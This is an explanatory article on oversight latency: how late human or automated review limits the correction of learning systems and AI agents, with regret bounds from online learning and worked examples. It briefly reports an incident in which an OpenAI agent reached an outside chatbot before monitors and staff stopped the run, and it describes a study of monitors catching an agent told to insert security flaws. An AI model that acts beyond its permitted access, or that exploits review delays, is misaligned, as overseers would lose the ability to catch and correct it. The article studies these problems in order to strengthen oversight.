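# Delayed Feedback in Learning Systems and How Late Human Oversight Can Come

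## What oversight latency is and how correction can fail

Delayed feedback is information about the quality of an action that arrives after the system has moved on to other actions. Nearly every system that learns, or that people supervise, works with some of it. Someone observes and judges the system's behaviour, and the judgement changes what the system does next. Oversight latency is the time between the behaviour and that change. A judgement has corrective power if it still lowers later error or harm when it arrives. A long enough latency destroys that power, and the threshold depends on how fast the system changes, how much harm it does per unit of time and whether anyone can undo the harm.

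In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He has the power to stop the line, and his judgement is correct, but it comes too late. Wiener compared this kind of trouble to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they get no feedback about their body's position.

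A recent AI case followed the same pattern over a shorter period. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot. An automated monitor flagged the behaviour for review within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The latency was therefore up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, about nine tenths of it after the human review had begun.

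### Where the time goes

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research divide the delay into three lags: from behaviour to flag, from flag to review, and from review to mitigation. A monitor that reads a conversation only after it ends lengthens the first lag. The second grows with traffic, because flagged records queue for review. If an incident sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, the last flag waits 100 weeks. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown that they could work fast enough.

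Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name four things a reviewer needs: useful evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to intervene, and a practical way to change the outcome. A reviewer who lacks either of the last two can finish a review in seconds and still leave the oversight latency unbounded.

Stopping a run also doesn't change the model. To change how it behaves next time, someone usually has to change its policy, the rule that decides what the system does in each situation. For a language model, the policy is in practice its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training therefore adds a further lag between the label (the recorded judgement) and the updated model. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this correction lag, the time from when someone gives feedback until the system's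 outputs consistently reflect it.

One study examined question-answering systems that look up documents before they reply. After an expert corrects a system that learns by retraining, it can keep giving the wrong answer until the retraining ends. The study's alternative stores each correction and retrieves it when a similar question comes up, so the correction takes effect almost at once. Across three benchmarks, the average score rose from 52.6 to 62.3 with stored corrections and from 52.5 to 57.3 with retraining. Cutting the retraining to about a twentieth of its steps shortened the lag but greatly reduced accuracy. The test favoured stored corrections because they were paraphrases of the questions that followed. Still, the results show that a company can shorten this part of the latency by changing how it applies corrections, without making reviewers faster.

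In large-scale training, people often judge only a sample of outputs, and developers train a reward model on those judgements to score outputs in their place. If people later change their minds about what counts as good, developers have to update the reward model and then train the policy against it before the policy reflects the new view. This delay is easy to miss because the reward model scores outputs instantly, which makes the loop look fast.

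### Late, rare and wrong feedback

Feedback can be prompt but rare. A company that reads one conversation in a million, within a minute of its end, has low latency but almost no coverage. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has often confused delayed effects with sparse rewards. When effects are delayed, actions may still cause outcomes very frequently, but later, whereas when rewards are sparse, actions change the outcome only in a few rare instances.

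Delay can make feedback scarce if the learner has to wait for each verdict before its next attempt. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a million checks, a volume typical of past successes in machine learning, would take 12 days at one second per check and 114 years at one hour per check, if they ran one after another. The paper's general formula gives the learner kB/τ verdicts, where B is the time budget, τ is the length of the feedback loop and k is the number of checks run in parallel. Enough parallel reviewers can therefore restore the number of verdicts, but they don't shorten the wait for each one.

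Wrong feedback is a separate problem that faster correction does not fix. Bang and colleagues corrupted the answers in their stored corrections while keeping the delay near zero. On one benchmark, HotpotQA, the system scored 44.8 before any expert correction. With uncorrupted answers and automatically retrieved evidence, it scored 52.5. With three quarters of the answers corrupted, it scored 32.5, lower than with no correction.

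Correction can also fail because human reviewers make poor judgements. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers about which of 125 agent actions were risky (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper also contrasts a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and inclined to click "approve". Pressure to answer quickly can thus shorten latency but make judgements worse.

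Reward can also come only at the end of a long task, as in chess, where the result arrives after the last move. The learner must then work out which of its many earlier actions deserves the credit. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated this difficulty from the scarcity of good actions in a deliberately simple mathematical model of an agent that chases a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, which make a hit rarer, but did not grow with the number of time steps before the reward. The end-of-task reward mainly added a later phase in which the agent straightened its path. The result does not carry over to every long task, but it shows that a long wait for reward within a task need not be what makes learning slow.

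*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) models a learner that plays whole episodes and sees the feedback for each one only some episodes later. During the delay, the learner keeps starting new episodes under a policy that nobody has yet corrected. Oversight latency puts an AI agent in the same situation when it keeps working while its earlier work waits for review.

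### Why hours are a poor unit

How much an hour's delay matters depends on what the system does in that hour. A thermostat may switch once, while a coding agent may run hundreds of commands. Some studies of AI agents therefore count steps. For example, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Counting steps makes slow and fast systems comparable because it measures how much each has done without review.

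For a system in training, delay is better measured in model updates than in elapsed time. Staleness is the number of updates since someone produced the data or the judge that a model is learning from. A label can be out of date after an hour if the model has changed in that time, or still fresh after a month if it has not. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly compare the typical interval between consequential changes to a deployed system with the time people need to assess a change and respond. If changes come faster than responses, oversight lags. They note that this alone does not prove a failure, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a company can postpone deployment until it is ready.

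The third unit is harm accrued. Ten thousand spelling corrections may do less damage than one bank transfer, so counting actions can mislead as badly as measuring time. Harm is the hardest of the three to measure, because somebody has to decide what to count and how to weigh it. Which unit matters depends on how correction might fail.

### Three ways for correction to fail

**Average error stops falling.** This test comes from online learning, the study of learning in rounds, where feedback on each choice informs later ones. In the easiest version, the learner sees how every available choice would have done, but in a bandit problem it sees only the result of the choice it made. AI oversight mostly resembles a bandit problem, since nobody grades the answers the model did not give. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) lets the feedback on a decision arrive some number of rounds later.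 *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) uses the simplest case, a constant lag of m rounds, so the learner always chooses without the latest m results.

Regret, the usual measure of success, is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If regret per round shrinks towards zero, the learner is still learning from the feedback, however late it arrives. A delay with a fixed upper limit need not prevent this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a controller that adjusts a setting whenever losses run above or below a target. A delay of at most D rounds adds only D/(t+1) to the guaranteed limit on average loss after t+1 rounds. With D at 100, that is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.001 after 100,000. Each loss still enters the correction exactly once, so the effect of the delay does not accumulate. However,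 this is a lenient test, because the average over a long enough run can be low even if early losses were severe.

**The loop becomes unstable.** Corrections then make things worse or never catch up. Whether this happens depends largely on gain, which is how strongly a correction responds to an observed error. In training, the learning rate acts as the gain. Suppose a shower runs one degree too warm, and the water takes as long to travel from tap to skin as the bather takes to make two turns of the tap. Each turn corrects by the full error felt at that moment. Without the delay, the first turn would fix the error. With it, the error at the tap runs 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 degrees, and the swings keep growing. If the bather corrects by only a fifth of the felt error, the same delay is harmless, and by the sixth turn the tap is within a twentieth of a degree of the right setting.

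Gentle corrections can also fail when the error grows by itself. If a fault doubles every day and a judgement takes three days to take effect, the fault will by then be eight times as large as the one the correction was meant for. Any estimate of how much delay a feedback loop can tolerate should therefore include the rate at which an uncorrected error grows.

**Harm becomes irreversible before the judgement arrives.** A late judgement may improve later actions but do nothing for the case that prompted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to assess an agent's actions while it is running, because its mistakes can be costly or irreversible. Review of finished outputs misses too much, and testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar view from the legal side.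 It distinguishes between review after the fact, intervention during an action and continuous monitoring of the system. For irreversible actions, it requires a way to intervene in real time, such as confirmation prompts before high-impact steps.

### One agent, three review times

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute around the clock, and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The first harmful action triggers a review, and the resulting judgement removes the fault completely. The agent keeps acting until that judgement arrives, so the number of further harmful actions depends on how long the review takes.

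| Latency | Further actions | Expected further harmful actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 week | 201,600 | about 202 | practically certain |

The count of harmful actions largely determines the result of the average error test. The agent takes about 10.5 million actions a year. With a week-long review, about 203 of them are harmful, or 1 in 52,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 without correction. A week-long review is acceptable by this measure, but only because the agent stays the same. If the company replaces the agent every week with a version that has a new fault of the same size, each week-old judgement concerns a version no longer in use, and the rate stays at about 1 in 1,000. A 30-minute review would still limit each version to fewer than two harmful actions on average.

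The count is based on a constant rate of harm, so it can't be used to judge stability. If the harmful share of actions doubled daily, by the end of the week it would be 128 times as high, or every action would be harmful. The table also doesn't show how strong the correction is. A judgement that made the agent refuse half its legitimate work would have removed the original fault but created another.

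The table leaves out the harmful action that triggered the review, which has already happened in all three rows and matters most when the harm is irreversible. Somebody can correct a misfiled document next week, along with the other 202, but if the agent deleted the only copy of a database, even 30 seconds was too late. Only a check before the action took effect would have helped, and a person who checked everything this agent does would face 28,800 requests a day. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes to limit the disruption by holding back only the steps that depend on an action awaiting approval, while the agent continues with the rest.

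## Theory: learning when feedback arrives late

A week-long review was acceptable by the average error test for an agent that stays the same. Researchers in online learning have worked out how far that result extends. Their guarantees hold even with long delays, but only under conditions that are often not met in the oversight of AI systems.

### Delay adds to regret or multiplies it

In the standard model, a learner plays T rounds. In each round it picks one of K actions and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Feedback on round t arrives at the end of round t+d, so d = 0 means no delay. The feedback includes a timestamp, so the learner knows which decision it belongs to.

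In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári found that delay only adds a term to the regret if each action's losses are independent random draws from a fixed distribution, but multiplies the regret if an adversary picks the losses. The adversary stands for the worst case, since the guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence of losses, even one nobody designed.

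For random losses, one method puts an ordinary learner, built for immediate feedback, inside a wrapper that keeps a queue of unused results for each action. When the inner learner selects an action, the wrapper supplies a stored result for it if there is one. Otherwise, the wrapper plays that action repeatedly until a result for it arrives. An old result is as informative as a new one, so the inner learner runs just as it would without delay. The only extra loss comes from the surplus plays during the wait. For each action, this loss is at most the action's average disadvantage times the largest number of its results outstanding at once.

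Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of a support assistant that fail in 5% and 10% of conversations, and it learns whether each conversation failed only 1,000 conversations later. The delay causes at most 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 extra failures, however long the assistant runs. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reduces this bound by a further factor of K, the number of options, which matches the known lower limit. Its algorithm is also close to optimal when an adversary chooses the losses, so a designer doesn't have to know beforehand whether losses will be random or adversarial.

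This additive result requires delays to be independent of the outcomes. In practice, bad outcomes may take longer to show. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which the delay is proportional to the loss. In its hardest case, feedback on the best action arrives immediately, but feedback on every other action takes at least a twentieth of the maximum delay. Unless the learner tries the best action early, it receives no feedback during that time, and its regret is of the order of the maximum delay. This regret is incurred only once, so its effect on the average regret per round shrinks as the run gets longer.

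### The adversarial case, step by step

Assume for now that the learner eventually sees what every action would have cost. Without delay, a good learner's regret is then about √(T ln K), leaving out constant factors. Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich showed in 2002 how to extend this to a fixed delay:

1. Start d+1 copies of the learner and let them take turns. Copy 1 plays rounds 1, d+2, 2d+3 and so on, copy 2 plays rounds 2, d+3, 2d+4 and so on.
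2. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, the feedback on its previous choice has arrived. Each copy therefore learns without any delay.
3. Each copy plays T/(d+1) rounds, so its regret is about √(T ln K/(d+1)).
4. The d+1 copies together have a regret of at most (d+1) × √(T ln K/(d+1)) = √((d+1)T ln K).

Step 4 works because each copy's regret is measured against the best action for its own rounds. That benchmark is at least as hard to match as the best single action for the whole run, so the sum of the copies' regrets is at least the total regret. The multiplier is √(d+1), roughly the square root of the delay, as *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) also notes in its review of earlier work.

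No learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. An adversary can draw new losses at the start of each block of d+1 rounds and keep them the same throughout the block. The first feedback from each block then arrives only after the block is over, so the learner effectively makes T/(d+1) decisions, each of which counts d+1 times as much. This gives the same bound, up to a constant factor. If each round's losses are instead drawn at random from a fixed distribution, late feedback is still useful for predicting future losses.

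For two actions and a million rounds, the formula gives these averages:

| Delay d (rounds) | Delay as a share of the run | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.8 |

In the last row, no feedback arrives before the run ends. The bound is useless there because a learner that flips a coin each round never has an average regret above 0.5.

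The average regret is about √((d+1) ln K/T), so it depends on the delay relative to the length of the run. A learner with delay d needs d+1 times as many rounds to reach the same average as one without delay. If the delay grows with the run but more slowly, the average regret still approaches zero. The average error test fails only when the delay grows in proportion to the length of the run. If the delay is always 1% of the run, the average stays near 0.08 whether the run lasts a million rounds or a billion.

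### Backlogs and reviewer capacity

A growing backlog can produce this kind of delay. Suppose reviewers work through records in order and judge one for every two the system produces. They reach the record from round t only in round 2t, so by the end of the run they have judged nothing from its second half. An adversary could make two actions equally good in the first half, then make one always succeed and the other always fail in the second. The learner would have no evidence for choosing between them, and its average regret over the whole run would be 0.25, no matter how long the run was.

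Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025) note in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* that regret must grow in proportion to T once the delays add up to order T², as they do in this example. The reviewers could avoid this with no extra work by judging every second record and discarding the rest, which would keep the delay constant.

Ryabchenko and colleagues asked how many pending cases a learner has to follow. In their model, the learner can follow at most C at a time and permanently loses the feedback on the rest. For a bandit problem with 10 actions, a million rounds and a delay of 1,000, their formula gives an average regret of 0.048 if the learner follows every pending case, 0.053 if it follows 20 and 0.11 if it follows only one. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. A small review team can therefore do nearly as well as one that reads everything, provided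 it samples sensibly and does not let a queue build up.

The capacity needed also depends on what each review reveals. In *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) studied problems in which the learner adjusts continuous settings. If the feedback shows which way to adjust them, a capacity that grows with the logarithm of T is enough. If the learner gets only a score for the settings it used, the bound worsens as the ratio of outstanding results to capacity grows. By analogy, a reviewer who explains how an answer should change may need to see far fewer cases than one who only rates it.

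### When the learner sees only its own results

In a bandit problem without delay, the best achievable regret is about √(KT). Running d+1 copies of a bandit learner raises the regret to √((d+1)KT). Joulani and his co-authors did not know whether this was optimal, because the lower-bound argument for full information does not carry over to bandits. In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) proved matching upper and lower bounds showing that the optimal regret is smaller, of order √((K+d)T) up to logarithmic factors.

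The number of actions and the delay are added under the square root. A delay of 100 rounds therefore raises regret by only about 5% when there are 1,000 actions, since the learner needs many rounds to try that many actions anyway, but more than triples it when there are 10.

Their method uses a single learner, which keeps a probability for each action and updates it whenever a result arrives. The proof depends on limiting how far these probabilities drift during the delay. If the learning rate is at most 1/(Ke(d+1)), where e is about 2.7, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1+1/d per round, or a factor of e over d rounds. A late result therefore still comes from a policy fairly close to the current one, but the small learning rate makes the learner adapt slowly.

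Real delays vary, and a guarantee based on the longest one can be far too pessimistic. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) bases its guarantee on W, the sum of the delays over all rounds. Its algorithm has regret of at most 4√(KT) + √(8W ln K), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The algorithm doesn't need to predict the delays. It counts the results still outstanding and takes smaller steps as that count grows.

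Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, and 99% of the verdicts on its choices arrive at once while 1% take 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the total delay W is 100 million, the same as if every verdict took 100 rounds, and the bound on average regret is 0.029. Running enough copies of the learner to cover the longest delay would give a bound of about 0.14, even with constant factors left out.

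A learner can also ignore extremely late results. Since the loss in a single round is at most 1, ignoring its feedback adds at most 1 to the regret. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, built an algorithm on this idea, and Zimmert and Seldin removed its need to know each delay in advance. In one example they discuss, the first few rounds have delays about as long as the whole run, and all later feedback is immediate. With two actions and a million rounds, about 1,700 rounds are delayed. Waiting for their feedback adds about 97,000 to the regret bound, while ignoring it adds at most about 1,700.

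Later work has made the approach more robust. *A Best-of-both-worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2023) reports that earlier proofs for algorithms that handle both random and adversarial losses failed if even one delay was as long as the run, and that skipping rounds with such delays fixes the proofs. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) extends the √W penalty to problems with a continuous range of actions, but its optimal guarantee against adversarial rewards requires the learner to know the total delay beforehand.

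### When actions change later situations

In a bandit problem, an action affects only the current round, but an AI agent's actions also change the situation it faces next. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability. Lancewicki and colleagues use it for their delayed episodes of H steps each.

Late feedback is a different problem from late observation. An agent that observes its state late does not know its current state when it acts, and the computation it needs to plan well grows exponentially with the delay. An agent that sees its current state but receives evaluations late does not have this problem. A person who steers an agent from an outdated display is therefore in a worse position than one who grades its finished episodes late.

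When the learner has full information about costs and knows the effects of its actions, regret grows as the square root of the sum of the number of episodes and the total delay, multiplied by a factor that depends on episode length. The copies method gives a much weaker guarantee because its bound depends on the longest delay, which a single missing verdict can make very large.

When the learner sees costs only along its own path, the 2020 analysis gave a weaker bound, with an exponent of 2/3 instead of 1/2. *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback* (van der Hoeven, Zierahn and colleagues, 2023) restored the exponent of 1/2 by bounding the effect of delay separately from the effect of seeing only one path. For S states, A actions and T episodes, its bound is H√(SAT) + H√W, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors for long runs. The delay term does not depend on the number of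 states or actions.

Suppose a learner faces an environment with 100 states and 5 actions, runs for a million episodes of 10 steps each, and receives feedback 100 episodes late. Leaving out constants and logarithms, exploration contributes about 224,000 to the total regret and the delay adds 100,000. The average regret is therefore about 0.32 per episode, out of a possible 10. In a large environment, a moderate delay may matter less than the amount there is to learn.

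This optimal bound holds only if the learner already knows how its actions change the state. If it must learn this from records that also arrive late, the delay term in the full-information bound of Lancewicki and colleagues is √(HS) times as large, or about 32 times in this example. They did not prove that this increase is necessary, since the lower bound stayed at H√W. The model also starts every episode from the same state, so no damage carries over from one episode to the next.

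### Holding harm to a target rate

Low regret doesn't guarantee little harm, since even the best fixed choice may be very harmful. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati therefore set a target for harm directly in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In their system, weaker overseers, such as small language models, score every action that an agent proposes. The more an action's scores differ from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing, the larger its penalty. The system then picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ makes it more cautious.

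After each judgement, the controller changes λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With a 5% target, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η. If every judgement arrives within D rounds, the average loss after t+1 rounds is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + D + 1)/(t+1),

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the default.

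Suppose the target is 5%, λ₀ = 0, λ* = 3, η = 0.3 and D = 500. After 10,000 rounds, the guaranteed limit is 10.1%, compared with 5.1% without delay. After 100,000 rounds, it is 5.5%, compared with 5.0%. The delay adds to the limit only once because the system does no harm while λ is above λ*. At the last moment before λ crosses that level, at most D+1 losses are still missing from the calculation, and no new ones follow.

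The average can hide very uneven behaviour, though. Suppose λ starts just below λ*, and every action except the default is harmful. With a delay of 500 rounds, the system takes 501 harmful actions before the first judgement changes its behaviour. The other 500 judgements then keep raising λ, although the system has already stopped. Since λ falls only slowly afterwards, the system takes only the default action, and so does nothing useful, for about 10,000 rounds. These rounds bring the average down to the 5% target.

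Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 coding tasks with an agent they often instructed to insert security flaws. With a 5% target, the system accepted flawed code in 5.0% of tasks. But the controller learned about each flaw immediately, so the experiment does not test the delay result. With only 300 tasks, a delay of 100 tasks would have raised the guaranteed limit by 33 percentage points.

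*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) proves a similar bound for models that output a set of possible answers and widen it when they make too many errors. The gap between actual and target risk shrinks to zero as long as the maximum delay grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper also limits the number of review slots, meaning how many predictions the system can follow up at once. Here too, a few well-used slots recover most of the benefit. With a maximum delay of 1,000 in a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the gap is about 0.03 with one slot, 0.006 with three and 0.001 with no limit.

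### What happens when the conditions fail

**Bounded losses.** All these results assume a cap on the loss per round, usually 1. A delay of 500 rounds can therefore add only about 500 units of loss, and a learner can give up on an overdue verdict without losing much. This reasoning fails if a single action can do unlimited or permanent harm. Overman and Bayati consider their method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

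Even with bounded losses, delay does more harm if the learner must never do much worse than a trusted default. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) proves that long delays force a trade-off between this safety and good performance relative to the best choice. The proof treats delay as batching, in which the learner commits to a batch of actions before it sees any of their results. To find something better than the default, the learner has to try actions that may be worse, and with a larger batch it risks losing more before it can find out that it was wrong.

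Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed choice for the whole run. If users' needs or attackers' methods change, the best choice changes too. Dynamic regret, which the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes, compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may change from round to round. The path length P is the sum of the distances between consecutive choices in that sequence.

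Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, proved that learners that eventually see which way to adjust their settings can keep dynamic regret to order √(average delay × T × (P+1)), where T is the number of rounds and P is the total distance the best setting moves. If the best setting moves one unit at regular intervals, the bound on average regret per round is about √(delay / interval), ignoring constants. With a delay of 100 rounds, the bound is 0.1 if the best setting moves every 10,000 rounds, but if it moves every 100 rounds, the bound rises to 1 and the guarantee is worthless.

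A longer run no longer helps, because the best setting keeps changing. The delay has to be short relative to the time between changes, however long the run is. The agent that its company replaced every week failed for the same reason.

*Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) extended such guarantees to settings without a fixed range by converting delay into a penalty for movement. Intuitively, old feedback misleads a learner only to the extent that the learner has moved since. A slow learner keeps this penalty low but takes longer to follow a moving target. No learner, fast or slow, can follow a target that moves unpredictably within every delay.

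**An environment that does not react.** Most of these bounds assume that the adversary fixes all losses before the run begins, but people react to what a system does. For example, a shop might offer discounts so often that its customers learn to wait for them. On any given day a discount is then the best choice, so the shop has little ordinary regret, even though its customers would have paid full price if it had never started discounting.

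*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduced policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss from a fixed choice if the environment had reacted to that choice all along. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), an adaptive adversary can force any learner, even one with low ordinary regret, to have policy regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. This happens even when feedback is not delayed. One early mistake may be enough if it permanently changes how the environment responds.

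Learning becomes possible again if the environment's reaction depends on only a limited number of recent actions. The learner can then repeat each action until earlier ones no longer affect the reaction, and measure the settled result. Without delay, this gives a policy regret of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for K actions and T rounds. With two actions and a million rounds, that works out to an average regret of about 0.013 per round, roughly nine times the figure for an ordinary bandit problem.

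Delay makes a reacting environment much harder to learn from if the feedback also arrives without timestamps. In some problems, the effects of an action spread over several later rounds, and the learner sees only the sum of everything that arrives in each round. If the environment doesn't react, Zimmert and Seldin report a known regret bound of order √(K × maximum delay × T ln K) for K actions over T rounds, so average regret per round still falls as T grows. But *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022) proves that with just two actions and an adversary that remembers only one round, every learner's expected regret by the usual measure grows in proportion to T. A company that sees only monthly complaint totals, from users who adapt to its product, may be closer to this case than to the one where late feedback does little harm.

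## Theory: labels that are ambiguous, selective or outdated when they arrive

The guarantees for late feedback mostly assume that lateness is the only problem with a result. But a missing result can look like a negative one, the first results to arrive may be unrepresentative, and the system may have changed by the time a result comes in.

### Silence can mean "no" or "not yet"

An advertiser wants to know an ad's conversion rate, the share of viewers who go on to buy something. It can observe a purchase but not a decision not to buy, so an hour after the ad appears, someone who will never buy looks the same as someone who will buy next week. According to Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), purchases can come up to a month later. An advertiser that counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer will underestimate the conversion rates of its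 recent ads, but one that waits a month will be working from old data.

Chapelle fitted two models together. One predicts p, the probability that a user ever buys. The other describes the delay, which he took to be exponential, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining buyers make their purchase each day. If the average delay is L days, the probability that a user is still silent after t days is

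(1 − p) + p × e^(−t/L).

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy later. Dividing the second term by the sum gives the chance that a silent user will still buy. With p at 10% and L at 5 days, that chance is 8.3% after one day, 1.5% after ten days and 0.03% after thirty. As *Display advertising* (2017) explains, Chapelle estimated the model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the recorded purchases and silences most probable. The fit therefore treats silence as weak evidence of a "no" after one day and as an almost certain "no" after a month.

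Early data barely distinguish a few fast buyers from many slow ones. In the example, 1.8% of users have bought after one day. If 20% of users eventually bought, with an average delay of ten days, the figure would be 1.9%. The two cases separate clearly only after a month, at 10% and 19%. An advertiser with one day of data therefore has to estimate the delay from older campaigns, and that estimate can be wrong. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and change over time.

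*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) avoids modelling the delay. In a linear bandit, the expected reward of an option is a weighted sum of its features, so the learner can use a result for one option to help estimate the rewards of similar ones. The learner in this paper uses a waiting window of m rounds. It counts a purchase as soon as it arrives, but if none arrives within m rounds, it records a permanent "no" and ignores any later signal. If a share τ of purchases arrives within the window, every estimated purchase rate shrinks to τ times its true value. The ranking of the options stays the same if the delay does not depend on the option.

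A short window leaves out purchases that arrive after it closes. Vernade and colleagues proved that with K options and T rounds, no learner can guarantee a regret below the order of √(KT/τ), where τ is the probability that a purchase arrives within the window. In one of their simulations, the average delay was 500 rounds and the window only 100, so τ was 0.18. The lower limit was therefore about 2.3 times as high as it would be if every purchase counted, and the learner's regret was still growing at a steady rate after 3,000 rounds.

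A long window has drawbacks too. The learner has to store every undecided case and allow for up to m missing results, which adds a term proportional to m to the regret bound. When the average delay was 100 rounds, windows of 100 and 500 rounds led to similar regret, although the shorter window captured 63% of purchases and the longer one 99%. Vernade and colleagues suggest a window of twice the average delay, which captures at least half the purchases whatever the shape of the delay distribution.

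The method fails if delays differ between options. Suppose 10% of users eventually buy after seeing ad A, half of them within the window, while 8% buy after seeing ad B, nine tenths of them within the window. The measured rates are 5% and 7.2%, so the learner picks the worse ad, however much data it collects.

A company that treats an answer as good because nobody has complained is also using a waiting window. The shop eventually hears about nearly every purchase, but many people who receive a bad answer never notice or never complain. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are faulty, one in five faulty answers eventually draws a complaint, and complaints take ten days on average. After a week of silence, the chance that an answer is faulty has fallen only to 4.5%, and even if the company waited forever, it would fall only to 4.0%. In this example, silence is very weak evidence of approval,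 and a longer window barely strengthens it. Checking a random sample of the silent cases would help more, because it would show how many faults go unreported.

### When bad results take longer to arrive

The delay can also depend on the outcome. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* gives the example of clinical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to appear.

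Suppose an assistant handles the same number of tasks every day and succeeds in 80% of them. Users confirm each success after one day, but each failure is reported only after 30 days. For the first month, a learner that averages the reports it has received will estimate a success rate of 100%.

| End of day | Success rate in reports received | If all missing results are failures | If all missing results are successes |
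|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| 60 | 89% | 79% | 90% |
| 365 | 81% | 80% | 82% |

The bias is 20 percentage points on day 10, 9 points on day 60 and about 1 point after a year. It shrinks because the reports on older tasks are complete. But if the company replaces the assistant every 30 days, each version has a perfect record until it is replaced. The bias can also persist if the number of tasks keeps growing. If that number doubles every 30 days, the reported success rate settles at about 89%, because the reported successes come from a busier period than the reported failures.

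A bias can change how options rank if it affects some more than others. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* tested such a case in a simulation with three options. Successes of the best option and failures of the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late, so at first the best option seemed always to fail and the others always to succeed. A standard method that permanently drops options once they look worse dropped the best one. Another common method, which picks the option with the highest plausible value, favoured the worse options early on and did not make up the loss within 60,000 rounds.

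The paper's remedy is for the learner to calculate two success rates for each option, one counting all missing results as failures and the other counting them all as successes. After allowing for chance, the learner drops an option only if its higher rate is below another option's lower rate. In the table, the true rate of 80% always lies between the two rates.

This caution slows learning. If delays are independent of outcomes, the regret bound depends on the median delay, so the slower half of the results hardly matters. If delays depend on outcomes and two options differ by 10 percentage points, the bound depends on how long it takes for 97.5% of the results to arrive. The paper's lower bound uses the time for 80% to arrive, so the relevant delay lies between the two.

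Some results never arrive. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) gives the example of a service that confirms correct and incorrect predictions at different speeds and leaves some unreported. Suppose two options, A and B, have identical visible records, and 10% of each option's results stay hidden. If A's hidden results are all successes and B's are all failures, A is better by 10 points. If the reverse is true, B is better by 10 points. The visible data are the same in both cases, so no learner can determine which option is better, however long it waits.

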